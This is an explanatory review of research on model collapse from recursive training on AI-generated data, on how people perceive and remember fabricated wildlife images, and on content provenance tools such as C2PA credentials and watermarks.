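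Rare items disappear more abruptly. Suppose one image in a collection of 1,000 bird images shows a rare species, and an image generator learns the proportions perfectly and makes 1,000 new images. Each has a 0.999 chance of showing some other species, so the probability that none shows the rare one is 0.999^1000, or about 0.37. If none does, a model trained only on the new images has no examples from which to learn the species.

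In another 26% of cases the species appears at least twice, so the average number of pictures stays at one. The loss happens because a species that has become too common can become rare again, but one that has reached zero can't recover. If the process continues long enough, the species has a 99.9% chance of disappearing.

Suresh and colleagues also worked out how quickly this happens. For an item that appears λ times in a large original collection, the probability that it is missing after k rounds is approximately:

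P(missing) = e^(−λ × g(k)), where g(1) = 1 and g(k + 1) = 1 − e^(−g(k))

| Pictures in the original collection | Missing after 1 round | After 10 rounds | After 100 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 37% | 84% | 98% |
| 10 | Less than 0.01% | 18% | 82% |
| 100 | Practically 0% | Practically 0% | 14% |

The number of training rounds it takes for a model to lose something is therefore roughly proportional to how often it appeared in the original data. A large corpus protects common words and birds very well, but it does much less for a beetle with only three photographs, because the protection depends on the number of photographs of that beetle.

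These examples leave out most of what real models do. An image generator can combine features it learned from different pictures, so it might draw something that isn't in its training data. Its limited size and its training method also cause mistakes that a perfect copier would not make.

### The experiments behind the worry

*AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* (Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues, *Nature*, 2024) brought the problem to wide attention. It describes two stages. In early collapse, a model loses information about rare items. In late collapse, its output bears little resemblance to the original data and usually has much less variety.

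The team further trained OPT-125m, a small language model from Meta, on Wikipedia articles. The model then wrote a continuation for each 64-token block of the articles, producing a dataset as large as the original. The team trained the next model on that dataset and repeated the process. When they gave the ninth-round model a passage about medieval church towers, its continuation listed jackrabbits with black, white, blue, red and yellow tails.

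When the team kept a random 10% of the original data in every round, performance declined only slightly. This result is more relevant to real corpora than the paper's famous jackrabbit example. The team also generated text with beam search, which looks for highly probable continuations. Unusual phrasings therefore had less chance of reaching the next round, which may have exaggerated the loss of variety.

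Hataya, Bao and Arai (2022), in *Will Large-scale Generative Models Corrupt Future Datasets?*, tested a single round on a larger scale. They started with ImageNet, a collection of 1.2 million photographs in 1,000 categories, and replaced some with images from Stable Diffusion. They trained programs to name the category of a real photograph. As a control, they replaced the same share with other real photographs collected through web searches. The table gives the accuracy of one program, ResNet-50.

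| Share replaced | With generated images | With other web photographs |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 75.7% | 75.7% |
| 20% | 74.5% | 75.1% |
| 40% | 72.6% | 73.9% |
| 80% | 65.3% | 68.3% |
| 100% | 15.7% | 61.3% |

Replacing up to 40% of the original photographs with generated images did only slightly more harm than replacing them with web photographs. The difference became large when no original photographs were left. Part of the reason is that some category names have several meanings, and the generator didn't always produce images of the right one. "Titi" is a South American monkey in ImageNet, but it is also the name of people, plants and places, and the generator produced images of some of those too.

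Hataya and colleagues also trained an image generator on the mixed collections. Its score on a standard measure of distance from real images, where lower is better, improved from 14.9 with no generated training images to 11.0 with 40%. Over the same range, the share of the real photographs' variety that it covered fell from 0.64 to 0.59, a loss that a developer would have missed by looking only at the distance score. With only generated training images, that share fell to 0.36.

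Alemohammad, Casco-Rodriguez and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Consuming Generative Models Go MAD*, trained a series of face generators, each on pictures from its predecessors. Within five rounds of training, the faces became visibly worse, and a faint cross-hatched pattern grew stronger with each round. Training on all the original photographs plus a growing pool of generated pictures slowed the decline but didn't prevent it.

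The team had better results when each round also included new real data. In tests with bell curves and handwritten digits, the distance between the generated and real data then settled at a fixed level. In the bell-curve simulations, a modest amount of generated data even helped, because it passed on information from real data that earlier models were trained on, but too much did harm.

People usually publish the best of several generated pictures, and Alemohammad and colleagues imitated this by making their generators favour typical, good-looking output. The quality of later models' pictures then held up better, but their diversity fell faster. People may select pictures in a similar way when they share them on the web, since they shared the blue "baby peacock" partly because it was pretty.

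In *Nepotistically Trained Generative Image Models Collapse* (2023), Bohacek and Farid retrained Stable Diffusion for five rounds on 900 pictures of faces, with different proportions of generated images. The model's faces became badly distorted even when only 3.3% of the pictures (30 of 900) were generated, but not when all of them were real. After training on a mixture with 25% generated faces, the model often put the same strange textures into pictures of other subjects, such as a dog walker in a field of sunflowers. Five more rounds of training on real faces only partly repaired the damage.

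The 3.3% figure probably doesn't apply to ordinary training. Bohacek and Farid retrained an already trained model on a tiny collection, going through it 50 times in each round, whereas a developer training a new model has millions or billions of pictures. Alemohammad and colleagues found that LAION-5B already contained pictures from several earlier generators. Stable Diffusion was trained on parts of LAION-5B and still learned to produce good images. But nobody counted the generated pictures, so their share may have been far below 3%.

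### Replacing data or adding to it

Most of the severe results come from experiments in which generated data replaced real data. On the web, publishing a new article doesn't delete the old ones, and crawl archives keep copies even after a site closes. *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* (Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues, 2024) therefore compared replacement with accumulation, in which each round adds generated data to all the earlier data.

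For linear regression, which fits a straight-line relationship to noisy data, they could calculate the error exactly. Let C be the error of the first model, trained on real data only. If each round replaces the data, every model adds as much new error as the first one had, and after n rounds the total is:

error with replacement = C × (1 + 1 + 1 + … + 1) = C × n

If the data accumulate, the batch from round i makes up only 1/i of the data at the time. Its noise shifts the fitted line by 1/i as much, and squaring this gives its share of the squared error:

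error with accumulation = C × (1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … + 1/n²) < C × π²/6

The first sum grows without limit as rounds are added, while the second stays below 1.65. The next table gives the error as a multiple of C. It includes a third case from the same paper, in which the dataset grows at the same rate but consists entirely of the latest model's output. It also includes a standard calculation for a dataset that grows with real data only.

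| Round | Replaced | Replaced by a growing generated set | Accumulated | All new data real |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 10 | 10 | 2.93 | 1.55 | 0.10 |
| 100 | 100 | 5.19 | 1.63 | 0.01 |

By round 100, only 1% of the accumulated data is real, yet the error is just 63% higher than at the start. The third column shows that the error keeps growing slowly if the original data are gone, even with a larger dataset. Accumulation keeps the error low compared with replacement, but the last column shows that a hundred times as much real data would have reduced it by 99%.

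Gerstgrasser and colleagues trained language models with 9 million to 125 million parameters on short children's stories. The error rose with each round when generated stories replaced the old ones, but stayed level or fell when generated stories were added to the old ones.

With pictures of faces, accumulation slowed the rise in error but didn't stop it. The models kept major differences between the faces, such as gender, but no longer seemed to produce details such as glasses and accessories. As the example of the rare species suggests, the average error can remain acceptable while a model loses something that only a minority of the pictures show.

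The language experiment was a poor test of that kind of loss. Its "real" data consisted of stories that GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 had written at a kindergarten reading level, so the stories contained few rare words or obscure facts for the later models to lose.

### How a small share can limit the gains from more data

Dohmatob, Feng and colleagues (2024), in *Strong Model Collapse*, ask what happens if a dataset keeps growing but a fixed share of it is always generated. They also start with linear regression. When there is plenty of data, the error is roughly:

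error = σ²d/n + p²c²

Here n is the number of training examples, d is the number of quantities the model must learn, and σ² is the noise in the data. The share of generated data is p, and c² measures how much the generated data's underlying pattern differs from the real one. More data shrinks the first term but not the second, so the error can't fall below p²c² unless the generated share shrinks towards zero.

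Dohmatob and colleagues write that this kind of collapse can occur when as little as 1% of the training data is generated. That is correct by their definition of collapse, but the effect at 1% is small. p² is then 0.0001, so the floor is 0.01% of the mismatch. The floor rises to 1% of the mismatch if 10% of the data is generated, and to almost 6% if 24% is.

Suppose σ² and c² are both 1 and 1% of the data is generated. With ten examples for each quantity to be learned, the error is about 0.1, and doubling the data halves it almost exactly. With 10,000 examples for each, the two terms are equal, and doubling the data reduces the error by only a quarter. Generated data therefore matters most to developers who have so much data that little other error remains.

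In the formula, any fixed share of generated data leaves some floor, so 1% is also not a threshold. Later papers sometimes treat it as one, and *Context Collapse* (2026) gives the figure as 0.1%. The height of the floor depends as much on the quality of the generated data as on its share. c² becomes smaller if newer generators imitate real data more closely, but adding more of their output doesn't average out a mistake they all make.

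In a test with GPT-2, a small language model from OpenAI, the team mixed generated children's stories with the originals. Even moderate amounts of generated text slowed the improvement that more training text would normally bring. The model kept improving throughout the range they tested, although they expect it would eventually stop.

These results are compatible with those of Gerstgrasser and colleagues. A model trained on accumulated data doesn't keep getting worse, but it improves less than it would with the same amount of real data. A developer would probably waste some computing and get a somewhat weaker model, which is much less serious than getting one that produces nonsense.

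Dohmatob and colleagues also argue that giving generated data less weight can remove the floor only if the weight shrinks towards zero as the dataset grows. But halving the generated data's effective share reduces the floor by three quarters, and weighting prevented collapse in the small models that Drayson and colleagues tested.

### What counts as collapse

Researchers disagree about model collapse partly because they use the term for different things. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, went through 28 papers and found eight definitions. Three concern the average error on real data, which may rise catastrophically, rise at all, or grow without limit. The others are:

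- variety shrinking to zero
- a change in how quickly error falls as the amount of data grows, the definition used in *A Tale of Tails* (2024)
- whole groups in the data disappearing or blurring together
- the loss of rare items
- output that the real data would never have contained

Researchers can draw opposite conclusions from the same result if they define collapse differently. When Alemohammad and colleagues kept their original photographs and added generated ones, the distance between generated and real faces doubled by the fifth round and then levelled off. They called this a failure because the models had become worse. Gerstgrasser and colleagues took the same graph as evidence that accumulating data avoids collapse, because the error had stopped growing.

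Schaeffer and colleagues also point out a mismatch in the mathematics behind the early warnings. Shumailov and colleagues proved that, with a fixed sample size, the expected distance between a repeatedly refitted bell curve and the original grows without limit. It grows because the fitted mean drifts a little in every round and nothing corrects the drift, not because the variance shrinks. In an early version of the Wikipedia experiment, the average error rose at first but then settled at 12.5% to 50% above that of the first model.

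According to Schaeffer and colleagues, the most catastrophic predictions depend on developers deleting all their old data, which they have no reason to do. Schaeffer was also an author of the accumulation study, so this isn't a neutral assessment. Still, the point about deleting data is sound. Schaeffer and colleagues do consider the loss of rare items a real threat that has received too little attention.

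Rare items could also vanish long before a model fails completely. *How Bad is Training on Synthetic Data?* (2024) uses the term "total collapse" for a model that has lost all information about the original data. Suresh and colleagues calculate that for a simple word-frequency model with a million words per round, that paper's guarantee of total collapse applies only after about a million rounds. Most of the words that appeared once would be gone within ten rounds.

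### Why developers use generated data on purpose

Many developers deliberately train models on generated text, which suggests that it isn't always harmful. For example, a language model wrote all the children's stories used in the experiment by Gerstgrasser and colleagues, and models with fewer than 10 million parameters can learn to write simple, coherent English from them. But these small models were learning from much stronger ones, and only for a single round.

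Checking can make generated data better than the model that produced it. Imagine a model that solves 30% of a set of programming problems. A developer runs its answers through a test that accepts 95% of correct programs and 5% of wrong ones. The correct share of the accepted programs is:

(0.30 × 0.95) / (0.30 × 0.95 + 0.70 × 0.05) = 89%

When a test filters the programs a model generates, a new model trained on the accepted programs gets data with far fewer mistakes than the old model made. The improvement comes from the test, which adds information the old model didn't have. Training loops that collapse have no such source of information. *Self-Correcting Self-Consuming Loops for Generative Model Training* (2024) studies the same idea in loops where people or expert rules correct the generated data before the next round.

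Selecting generated data for training works best where the data can be checked easily and reliably, as programs and arithmetic can. A program can't test whether peacock chicks are brown without a trustworthy photograph, and the models that score pictures for curation may give a higher score to a picture of a blue chick. Selection by appearance or fluency can speed up the loss of variety, as it did in experiments by Alemohammad and colleagues. Checked programs can also become repetitive if the model keeps solving easy problems in the same way.

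Developers also have language models rewrite real web pages, for example by turning a rambling forum discussion into clear questions and answers. The facts still come from people, so the model doesn't have to produce them from memory. But the model can drop unusual details or add false ones. Developers who keep the original pages can still recover the dropped details.

We can learn little from this about accidental contamination. A developer who has text rewritten for training knows where it came from, chooses the model that rewrites it and can measure the effect of different amounts. The generated pages in a web crawl come from unknown models and prompts, and often nobody has checked them.

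*SynthSentry* (2026) describes a program that estimates how contaminated a whole corpus is by looking for a smaller vocabulary, missing rare phrases and changes in how predictable the text is to several language models. In an experiment, models trained on contaminated text showed no loss of accuracy, while removing more text than was contaminated risked doing harm. The experiment was small, covered only English and used text from a single round of generation, so it is evidence about mild contamination, not about many rounds of training on generated text.

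By late 2026, the usual advice had become fairly moderate. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, reports that repeated training on purely generated data brings diminishing gains and eventually does harm, and that models are more fragile when their generated data comes from a few sources instead of many. The standard remedy is to keep real human data in the mixture.

### Better models and the loss of rare facts

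Language models have improved greatly since 2023, while the estimated share of web pages that are AI-generated has risen from almost nothing to about a quarter. If even a small share of generated text quickly ruined models, developers would have noticed by now and had to stop using recent crawls. In Hugging Face's test, the crawls of early 2024 still produced good models.

The improvement in newer models is weaker evidence against slower or narrower harm. Developers have also increased computing power, improved their filters, and added checked programs and other specially made data to the training material. Any of these changes could outweigh a small loss from contaminated pages. Nobody can compare today's models with ones trained in the same way on a web without generated text.

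The web has also been through only a handful of rounds of training at most, because ChatGPT appeared in November 2022 and training a new model on a new crawl takes months. Each round included a great deal of human writing. The calculations for 100 rounds may never apply, because developers can change their methods long before then.

Rare knowledge could decline with little effect on the usual test scores. Suppose 1% of a test's questions concern obscure facts, and a new model answers 20% of those correctly where the old one answered 40%. That drop lowers the overall score by only 0.2 percentage points, and a one-point improvement on the other questions would more than offset it.

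*Position* (2026), which discusses languages with little text online, argues that models are more likely to become narrow than to produce gibberish. Minority languages and dialects are already rare in training data, so they would be among the first to fade. Filtering out generated text could make this worse, because the open Pangram detector often mistakes bilingual pages for generated text.

Keeping old archives offers some protection. A fact that people wrote about in 2015 then remains in the corpus, so it can't vanish as the rare bird did, but it can be diluted. If a collection of 1,000 pictures has one of the bird, and a developer adds 9,000 generated pictures without it, the bird appears in only one of 10,000. A model may then see it too seldom to learn it well. *Agentic Large Language Models* reports a related problem in which small models trained on the output of larger ones often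 fail on rare knowledge.

Archives of pages from before ChatGPT contain nothing about newer subjects. For example, models can learn about a beetle that scientists first described in 2025 only from what people have published since. If chatbots write most of the later pages about it, those pages can only repeat or distort what a few people wrote.

It is also unclear how much the results for a single line of models apply to a web filled with the output of many different ones. In most of the experiments, each model learned from its own predecessor, so the same flaws came back in every round, like the cross-hatching on the generated faces. Models from different companies might have different flaws that partly cancel out, but they might also share many flaws because they train on overlapping data. *What happens when generative AI models train recursively on each others' outputs?* (2025) notes that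 few researchers had studied such training over the long term, and Dolezal and colleagues still described the question as open in 2026. They expect any effect to be mainly on the first stage of training, which uses web pages, because the later stages mostly use data made for the purpose.

Training a chatbot to give the answers people prefer makes its output less varied, even if its original corpus contained no AI text, so a narrower range of answers wouldn't prove that generated web pages were responsible. To separate the two causes, researchers could train pairs of models in the same way, one on a recent crawl and the other on that crawl with human-written pages in place of the generated ones. Before any preference training, they would have to test both models on facts that appear only a few times in the corpus. They would also have to repeat the comparison as new crawls come in.

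## What people learn from fabricated pages and images

No developer filters the generated pages and images that people see. A false picture misinforms them if they take it for real and remember it. Researchers have often tested how well people spot generated images, but they know much less about what happens afterwards.

### Can people tell?

In *We are not able to identify AI-generated images* (Pavão, 2025), 165 people sorted pictures of men and women into real and AI-generated and got 54% right, barely better than guessing. In *Human Factors in Detecting AI-Generated Portraits* (Kim and Kim, 2026), 1,664 people did a similar task with portraits and got 85% right on average.

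Part of this gap probably comes from how the researchers chose their images. Pavão gave captions of real photographs to the image generator Midjourney, ran each prompt several times and kept the most realistic results because he wanted to test the hardest cases. Kim and Kim used portraits from ChatGPT-4o and Imagen 3, and their participants first practised on four images with the answers shown. Anyone who noticed a painted look during practice could watch for it afterwards.

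The score depends on which pictures are tested. Suppose a generator makes ten pictures, one of which fools 60% of viewers while the others each fool 20%. Viewers would be fooled 24% of the time in a test of all ten, but 60% of the time in a test of only the most convincing one.

*Characterizing Photorealism and Artifacts in Diffusion Model-Generated Images* (2025) measured how hand-picking generated pictures affects how convincing they are. The researchers picked 450 generated pictures of people from more than 3,000 and mixed them with 149 photographs. Visitors to a public website correctly identified 76% of the generated pictures and 74% of the photographs, not counting images that were too easy. For 39 of the generated pictures, the team ran the same prompts again and kept all 482 results. The hand-picked pictures were more convincing than 84% of these unselected ones. Selection mattered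 most for the most convincing fakes. For hand-picked pictures that people recognized only 30% to 50% of the time, accuracy was 31 percentage points higher on the unselected versions.

Low scores like Pavão's therefore apply better to pictures someone has carefully chosen to look real, and higher scores to pictures a website publishes in bulk. People sharing pictures on social media also select them, but not always for realism. For example, the blue "baby peacock" spread widely despite its deformed toes.

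How often people recognize generated images also depends on the generator. In *What you see is not what you get anymore*, Högemann, Betke and Thomas (2025) showed images of landscapes, buildings and interiors to 104 adults, who recognized 64% of the generated images overall but only 29% of those from FLUX.1-dev. That implies about 72% for the other four models. Each model supplied only five images, so one or two unusually convincing ones could have changed its result considerably. In a larger test, *How good are humans at detecting AI-generated images?*, Roca, Cintron Roman and colleagues (2025) collected about 287,000 judgments from more than 12,500 people, who were right 62% of the time.

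A single accuracy figure doesn't show how prone people are to calling everything AI-generated. Someone who answers "AI" every time identifies every generated image correctly but gets every photograph wrong, so the table compares how often people answered "AI" for each kind of item. It includes *Seeing is not always believing* (2023), which tested an earlier generation of images, and *DF26* (2026), which tested video.

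| Study | Generated items called AI | Real items called AI | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Seeing is not always believing* | 56% | 33% | 23 points |
| *Characterizing Photorealism and Artifacts in Diffusion Model-Generated Images* | 76% | 26% | 50 points |
| Pavão | 52% | 44% | 8 points |
| *DF26*, clips from one generator | About 24% | 24% | About 0 |

A difference of zero means people can't tell the two apart. The generator in the last row started its clips from the first frames of the real videos people compared them with, so differences in subject don't explain the result. The table doesn't show a trend over time, because the studies used different material and selected it differently.

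Accuracy also fell with age in Kim and Kim's test, by about 0.6 percentage points per year among people using phones. The decline was less than half as steep on computers, perhaps partly because details are easier to see on a larger screen. Practice may help, as *Generative AI Literacy Training Improves Intelligence Analysts' Discrimination* (2026) reports better results after training. *Frontier vision-language models have overtaken young adults at detecting AI-generated portraits* (2026) found that the best AI models now outperform young adults at this task, though they are worse at estimating how likely they are to be right.

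All these tests probably overstate how often people notice fakes in everyday life, because participants know that some of the images are generated and look for them. They also have time to look closely. People using the website for *Characterizing Photorealism and Artifacts in Diffusion Model-Generated Images* recognized generated pictures 72% of the time when they saw them for one second and 82% of the time when they had 20 seconds. Someone scrolling through a feed may look at a picture for about a second and never ask where it came from.

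### Repetition, memory and correction

People tend to find a statement more believable if they have seen it before, which psychologists call the illusory truth effect. *The Truth About the Truth* (Dechêne, Stahl and colleagues, 2010) combined earlier experiments and found an average effect of roughly 0.4 to 0.5 standard deviations. If believability follows a bell curve, that would move an average statement above about two thirds of the others.

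*Prior Exposure Increases Perceived Accuracy of Fake News* (Pennycook, Cannon and Rand, 2018) found that seeing a false headline once, in the format used on Facebook, made people rate it as more accurate later, both in the same session and a week afterwards. The effect remained even when the story was labelled as disputed by fact-checkers. It did not appear for absurd statements, such as the claim that the earth is a perfect square. A blue peacock chick isn't absurd to someone who knows that adult males are blue, so repetition could plausibly make it more convincing.

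An altered picture can also change what people remember about an original they have already seen. Pataranutaporn, Archiwaranguprok and colleagues (2024), in *Synthetic Human Memories*, showed 200 people a set of photographs and gave them an unrelated task. They then divided them into four groups of 50, which saw one of the following:

- the same photographs again
- AI-edited versions of the photographs
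- AI-generated videos based on the originals
- AI-generated videos based on the edited versions

The last group had 2.05 times as many false memories as the group that saw the same photographs again, and was 1.19 times as confident in them. The edited photographs also increased false memories, but less. The groups were small. The experiment also tested memories of photographs people had only just seen, so it doesn't show that a picture could overwrite a familiar memory. The experiment is most relevant to retouched photographs of real events. Most people who saw the blue chick probably had no memory of a real one to distort, so the fake may have been their first impression.

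Corrections undo most of the damage when people read them. Walter and Tukachinsky (2020), in *A Meta-Analytic Examination of the Continued Influence of Misinformation in the Face of Correction*, compared people who had seen a falsehood and its correction with people who had seen neither. The falsehood still had a detectable effect, but the correlation was only about 0.05 in size. The bigger problem outside the laboratory is that someone who saw a fake in a feed may never come across the article debunking it.

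### Animals that look like pets

The most relevant experiments on how unreal animal images affect people used ordinary photographs. Van der Meer, Botman and Eckhardt (2019), in *I thought I saw a pussy cat*, interviewed 649 people at Dutch railway stations. Each person saw one picture of a lion, cheetah or caracal against a white background, in the wild, walking with a woman, or being petted by her.

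People who saw the petting picture were more likely to want to pet the animal than people who saw it against a white background (odds ratio 1.91). For example, if 25% of people wanted to pet the animal after seeing the plain picture, about 39% would want to after seeing the petting picture, with a wide 95% confidence interval of 28% to 51%. People who saw the petting picture also had 3.23 times the odds of calling the animal sweet instead of dangerous.

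The picture had no detectable effect on whether people thought the species was endangered. It also had no clear effect on whether they thought the animal might make a nice pet, but only 7% of respondents thought it might, too few to rule out a substantial effect. *Wildlife Photos on Social Media* cites another study, of a wider range of animals, in which people were more likely to think an animal would make a good pet when the picture showed a person close to it.

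These results make it plausible that an AI video of an affectionate leopard would make leopards seem safer. However, van der Meer and colleagues measured what people said right after seeing a picture, not what they did later. Many of those who wanted to pet a wild cat also seemed to know that this was unwise, since 62% of them said that wild cats were unsuitable for tourists to pet.

*Context Matters* compared reactions to two Facebook videos of Barbary macaques, one of them in an unnatural setting. Its results suggest that such settings can weaken the link between people's environmental values and their attitudes to conservation. But with only two videos, the effect of the setting is hard to separate from that of any other differences between them.

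An appealing but inaccurate picture could also raise money for conservation while teaching people the wrong anatomy. According to *Evolution of European bison image and its implications for current species conservation*, a review found that people's willingness to support conservation depended on how appealing animal pictures were and how often people saw them, not on anatomical accuracy. *A scoping review into the impact of animal imagery on pro-environmental outcomes* describes the overall effect of popular portrayals of animals as debated. One difficulty is that people who already care about nature watch more wildlife programmes, so simply comparing viewers with non-viewers can't show what the programmes changed.

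Many people knew little about wildlife before image generators became popular. Atmos' *AI-Generated Animals Are Distancing Us From Nature* cites a 2021 survey of 149 first-year biology students at Oxford, in which only 56% could name five local bird species. To measure the effect of AI images, researchers would need to test people's knowledge of wildlife before and after they see such images, and compare the change with the change in people who see accurate pictures.

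### Documented incidents and expert concerns

In August 2026 the news agency AFP reported that conservationists were worried about AI-generated wildlife pictures. According to La Nación's version of the story, *Imágenes de animales salvajes creadas con IA suponen una amenaza* (2026), AFP's fact-checkers had examined dozens of these pictures, including one of an orangutan cradling leopard cubs. Many posts had no AI label from the platform, even when the user's caption said the image was AI-made.

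José Guerrero Casado, a zoologist at the University of Córdoba, told AFP that misunderstanding animals can lead people to get too close to them. He mentioned a snow leopard in Xinjiang that attacked a woman when she approached to photograph it. AFP doesn't report that she had seen any AI images, so the case shows the danger of such encounters but isn't evidence that fakes cause them. Guerrero Casado also worries that misleading pictures make it harder for people to identify species, which could distort their sense of how many animals there are and where they live. Chris Lewis of the charity Born Free fears that images of affectionate-looking animals will increase demand for exotic pets and tourist photographs.

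An entry in the OECD's AI incident monitor, *AI-Generated Animal Images Cause Harm to Wildlife and Humans*, says that such pictures have led to injuries. The entry's text is AI-generated and describes no specific injury. AFP's story, which covers much of the same material, doesn't attribute any injury to a fake image.

False alarms are better documented. Mongabay (2026) reports that the head of a local conservation group in Djibouti, where lions are extinct, believed a video of a lioness on a road there and forwarded it to international cat specialists, who recognized it as fake. Government officials had also asked him whether it was real. In the Indian state of Maharashtra, fake photographs of a leopard caused panic, and the forestry department issued a warning. In Russia, the authorities charged the creator of a fake tiger attack video with spreading misleading content that could cause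 public alarm.

Conservationists also fear that people will kill predators because of fake attack videos. The Wildlife Society's *Q&A* reports concern that such videos could influence policy debates and funding. Mongabay found it unclear whether anyone had yet harmed an animal because of a fake. Such cases could be hard to identify, because a farmer who kills a leopard may have lost livestock as well as seen a fake video.

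Some fakes illustrate real events. In October 2026, after a tiger killed a man, an AI-generated image supposedly showing the attack spread on social media, according to Full Fact's *Fake image of wildlife park tiger attack circulates online* (2026). Someone who believed the image would be right that the attack took place but could be wrong about how it happened.

### Doubting real photographs

When people learn that convincing fakes exist, they may start to doubt genuine pictures. Jenny Roberts of the conservation organization WWF told AFP that when the group published footage of a tigress with five cubs, the first such footage from China, people on social media asked whether it was AI-generated.

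In tests of image recognition, people often mistake real photographs for AI-generated ones. Pavão's participants did so for 44% of the real photographs, compared with 33% in *Seeing is not always believing* in 2023. These rates are probably higher than in everyday life, because a quiz about fakes makes people suspicious. Participants in the study of hand-picked pictures initially called 63% of images fake, but they became less inclined to do so after seeing a few.

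Even fairly accurate viewers can suspect more real pictures than fake ones when most pictures are real. If 100 pictures in a feed of 1,000 are generated, a viewer who recognizes 76% of generated pictures and wrongly suspects 26% of photographs would suspect 76 fakes and 234 real photographs, so about three quarters of the suspicions would be wrong. People told to be more suspicious would catch more fakes, but they would also reject more real photographs unless they got better at telling the two apart.

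Scientists have to do more checking when an image might be fake. Urs Breitenmoser, a cat specialist at the International Union for Conservation of Nature, told Mongabay that a camera-trap picture may no longer be enough to show that a species has returned to a country. Extra checking helps keep fakes out of species records, but it can delay recognition of a real discovery. Nobody seems to have measured how much time the checking takes or how many genuine records scientists have rejected.

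Doubt about whether news is real can help people deny something they did. Schiff, Schiff and Bueno (*The Liar's Dividend*, 2024) showed more than 15,000 American adults reports of real political scandals, with hypothetical responses from the politicians. Politicians regained some support when they falsely called a written report misinformation. The same claim was largely ineffective when the evidence was a video, and it did not reduce general trust in the media. The video result may not last, because viewers have more reason to question videos now that some generated clips are indistinguishable from real ones.

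Luke Hunter of the Wildlife Conservation Society told Mongabay that fakes might encourage people to check more carefully what they see. That would help if they looked for the original source, but not if they dismissed anything unusual.

### A model of knowledge collapse

Public knowledge could narrow even if AI answers were all accurate. *AI and the Problem of Knowledge Collapse* (Peterson, 2024) models how this might happen. The model represents all knowledge as a bell-shaped distribution, with common knowledge in the middle and rare knowledge in the tails. People can learn from the full distribution, or more easily from an AI source that covers only the middle. The model then pools what they learn to form public knowledge.

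The choice between the two sources can be simplified to one inequality. If c is the cost of the full source, d is the AI discount, and V is the value a person expects from each source, that person chooses AI when:

d × c > V(full) − V(AI)

Suppose a thorough search takes 10 euros' worth of time and effort, and the AI discount is 20%. Someone who expects the thorough search to be worth only 1 euro more will use AI and save 2 euros, while someone who expects it to be worth 3 euros more will do the thorough search.

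Using an AI source can make sense for each person and still leave everyone with less knowledge. Suppose knowledge follows a bell curve, the AI source covers only what lies within one standard deviation of the middle, and 80% of people use it. About 32% of the curve lies outside that range, but only the other 20% of people still draw on it, so rare knowledge makes up about 6% of the pooled material. People who later rely on that pool may not realize what is missing.

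Peterson measures the damage with the Hellinger distance between the true distribution p and public knowledge q:

H = √(½ ∫ (√p(x) − √q(x))² dx)

The distance between public beliefs and the truth is 0 when the two are identical and 1 when they don't overlap. In the default version of the model, a 20% discount on AI-generated content left public beliefs 2.3 times as far from the truth as no discount did.

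Collapse isn't inevitable in this model, because people, unlike a language model in training, can choose their sources. As rare knowledge becomes scarcer, finding some adds more to what the public knows and so becomes more valuable. If people notice this quickly enough, they return to the full source. The outcome depends on how large the discount is and how fast people learn what they are missing.

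The most questionable assumption is that AI covers only the middle. This fits a chatbot that answers from memory and tends to give the most common view, but it fits less well when the chatbot searches the web and finds an obscure page the user would never have found. Easy access to answers could also broaden knowledge if people used it to explore subjects they would otherwise have ignored. On the other hand, the model leaves out false information, so it would not account for the harm from a picture of a poisonous mushroom labeled with an edible species' name.

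The 2.3 comes from a simulation, not from observations of real people. To test the idea, researchers could randomly assign people to research the same subjects for several months with either a chatbot or a conventional search engine and library. They would then count how many different correct facts the members of each group had learned between them, especially rare ones. The model would be supported if the chatbot users knew more individually but less as a group. The researchers could then offer a reward for rare facts, to see whether the chatbot users went back to the slower sources and could still find what they needed there.

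## Marking, tracing and labelling generated content

People often can't tell a good fake from a photograph, so a searcher who doubts a picture needs other evidence of where it came from. The file may have a signed record attached, the pixels may contain an invisible pattern, or a program may find statistical traces of AI in the picture. This evidence concerns only the picture's origin and can't show whether its content is accurate, such as whether peacock chicks are blue.

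### Signed metadata

The main standard for signed records comes from the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), an industry group that draws on projects by Adobe, the BBC and Microsoft, according to *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026). Each record, called a Content Credential, holds statements about the file, such as when it was created, which tools changed it and whether any of them used AI.

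C2PA explains the process in a guide for general readers. When a camera or editing program saves a picture, it runs the picture through a hash function, which turns it into a long number. Changing a single pixel gives a completely different number. The camera or program writes the number into the record and signs the record with a private key that only the signer holds. Anyone can check the signature with the matching public key, recompute the number from the picture and compare it with the one in the record. With a 256-bit hash, the chance that an altered picture gives the same number is about 1 in 10^77. To identify signers, C2PA (2025) uses the same type of certificate that websites use for secure connections.

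A valid credential proves that a particular signer issued the record and that neither the record nor the picture has changed since. It does not prove that the recorded information is accurate, because a signer can be mistaken or lie. A bird keeper could sign an untouched photograph of a duckling with the caption "baby peacock", and the credential would still be valid. C2PA itself writes that credentials do not indicate whether the information is true, and *Verifying Provenance of Digital Media* (2026) similarly distinguishes a file's history from whether it truthfully represents the world. *From Forensics to Ecosystems* (2026) therefore claims too much when it describes the signature as assurance that the recorded information is accurate.

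The record is stored beside the pixels in the file, so it is lost when only the pixels are copied, as happens with screenshots, re-encoding and most uploads. An ordinary editing program may also keep the record without updating it. If someone crops a picture in such a program, the hash no longer matches, and a checker can tell that the file changed but not whether someone cropped the picture or altered what it shows.

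C2PA's remedy is to keep a copy of the record online and use the picture to find it. An invisible watermark in the pixels can point to the copy. A fingerprint, which is a code computed from the picture's visual features, can also do this when a program compares it with a database of known pictures. Fingerprinting does not require changing the picture.

### Invisible watermarks

An invisible watermark is a pattern too faint for people to see that a matching detector can find. *Adoption of Watermarking Measures for AI-Generated content* (Rijsbosch, van Dijck and Kollnig, 2025) describes several places to put one. A program can adjust the pixels of a finished picture, or the mathematical components that image compression breaks it into. A diffusion model, which makes a picture by gradually removing noise, can instead start from noise that already contains the pattern.

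The statistics are easiest to see in text. KGW, a watermark for language models, uses a key to sort the possible next words into a "green" and a "red" list at each step, and makes the model favour green ones. If half of all words are green, a text of T words without the watermark should contain about T/2 green words. The detector measures how far the actual number, G, exceeds that:

z = (G − T/2) / √(T/4)

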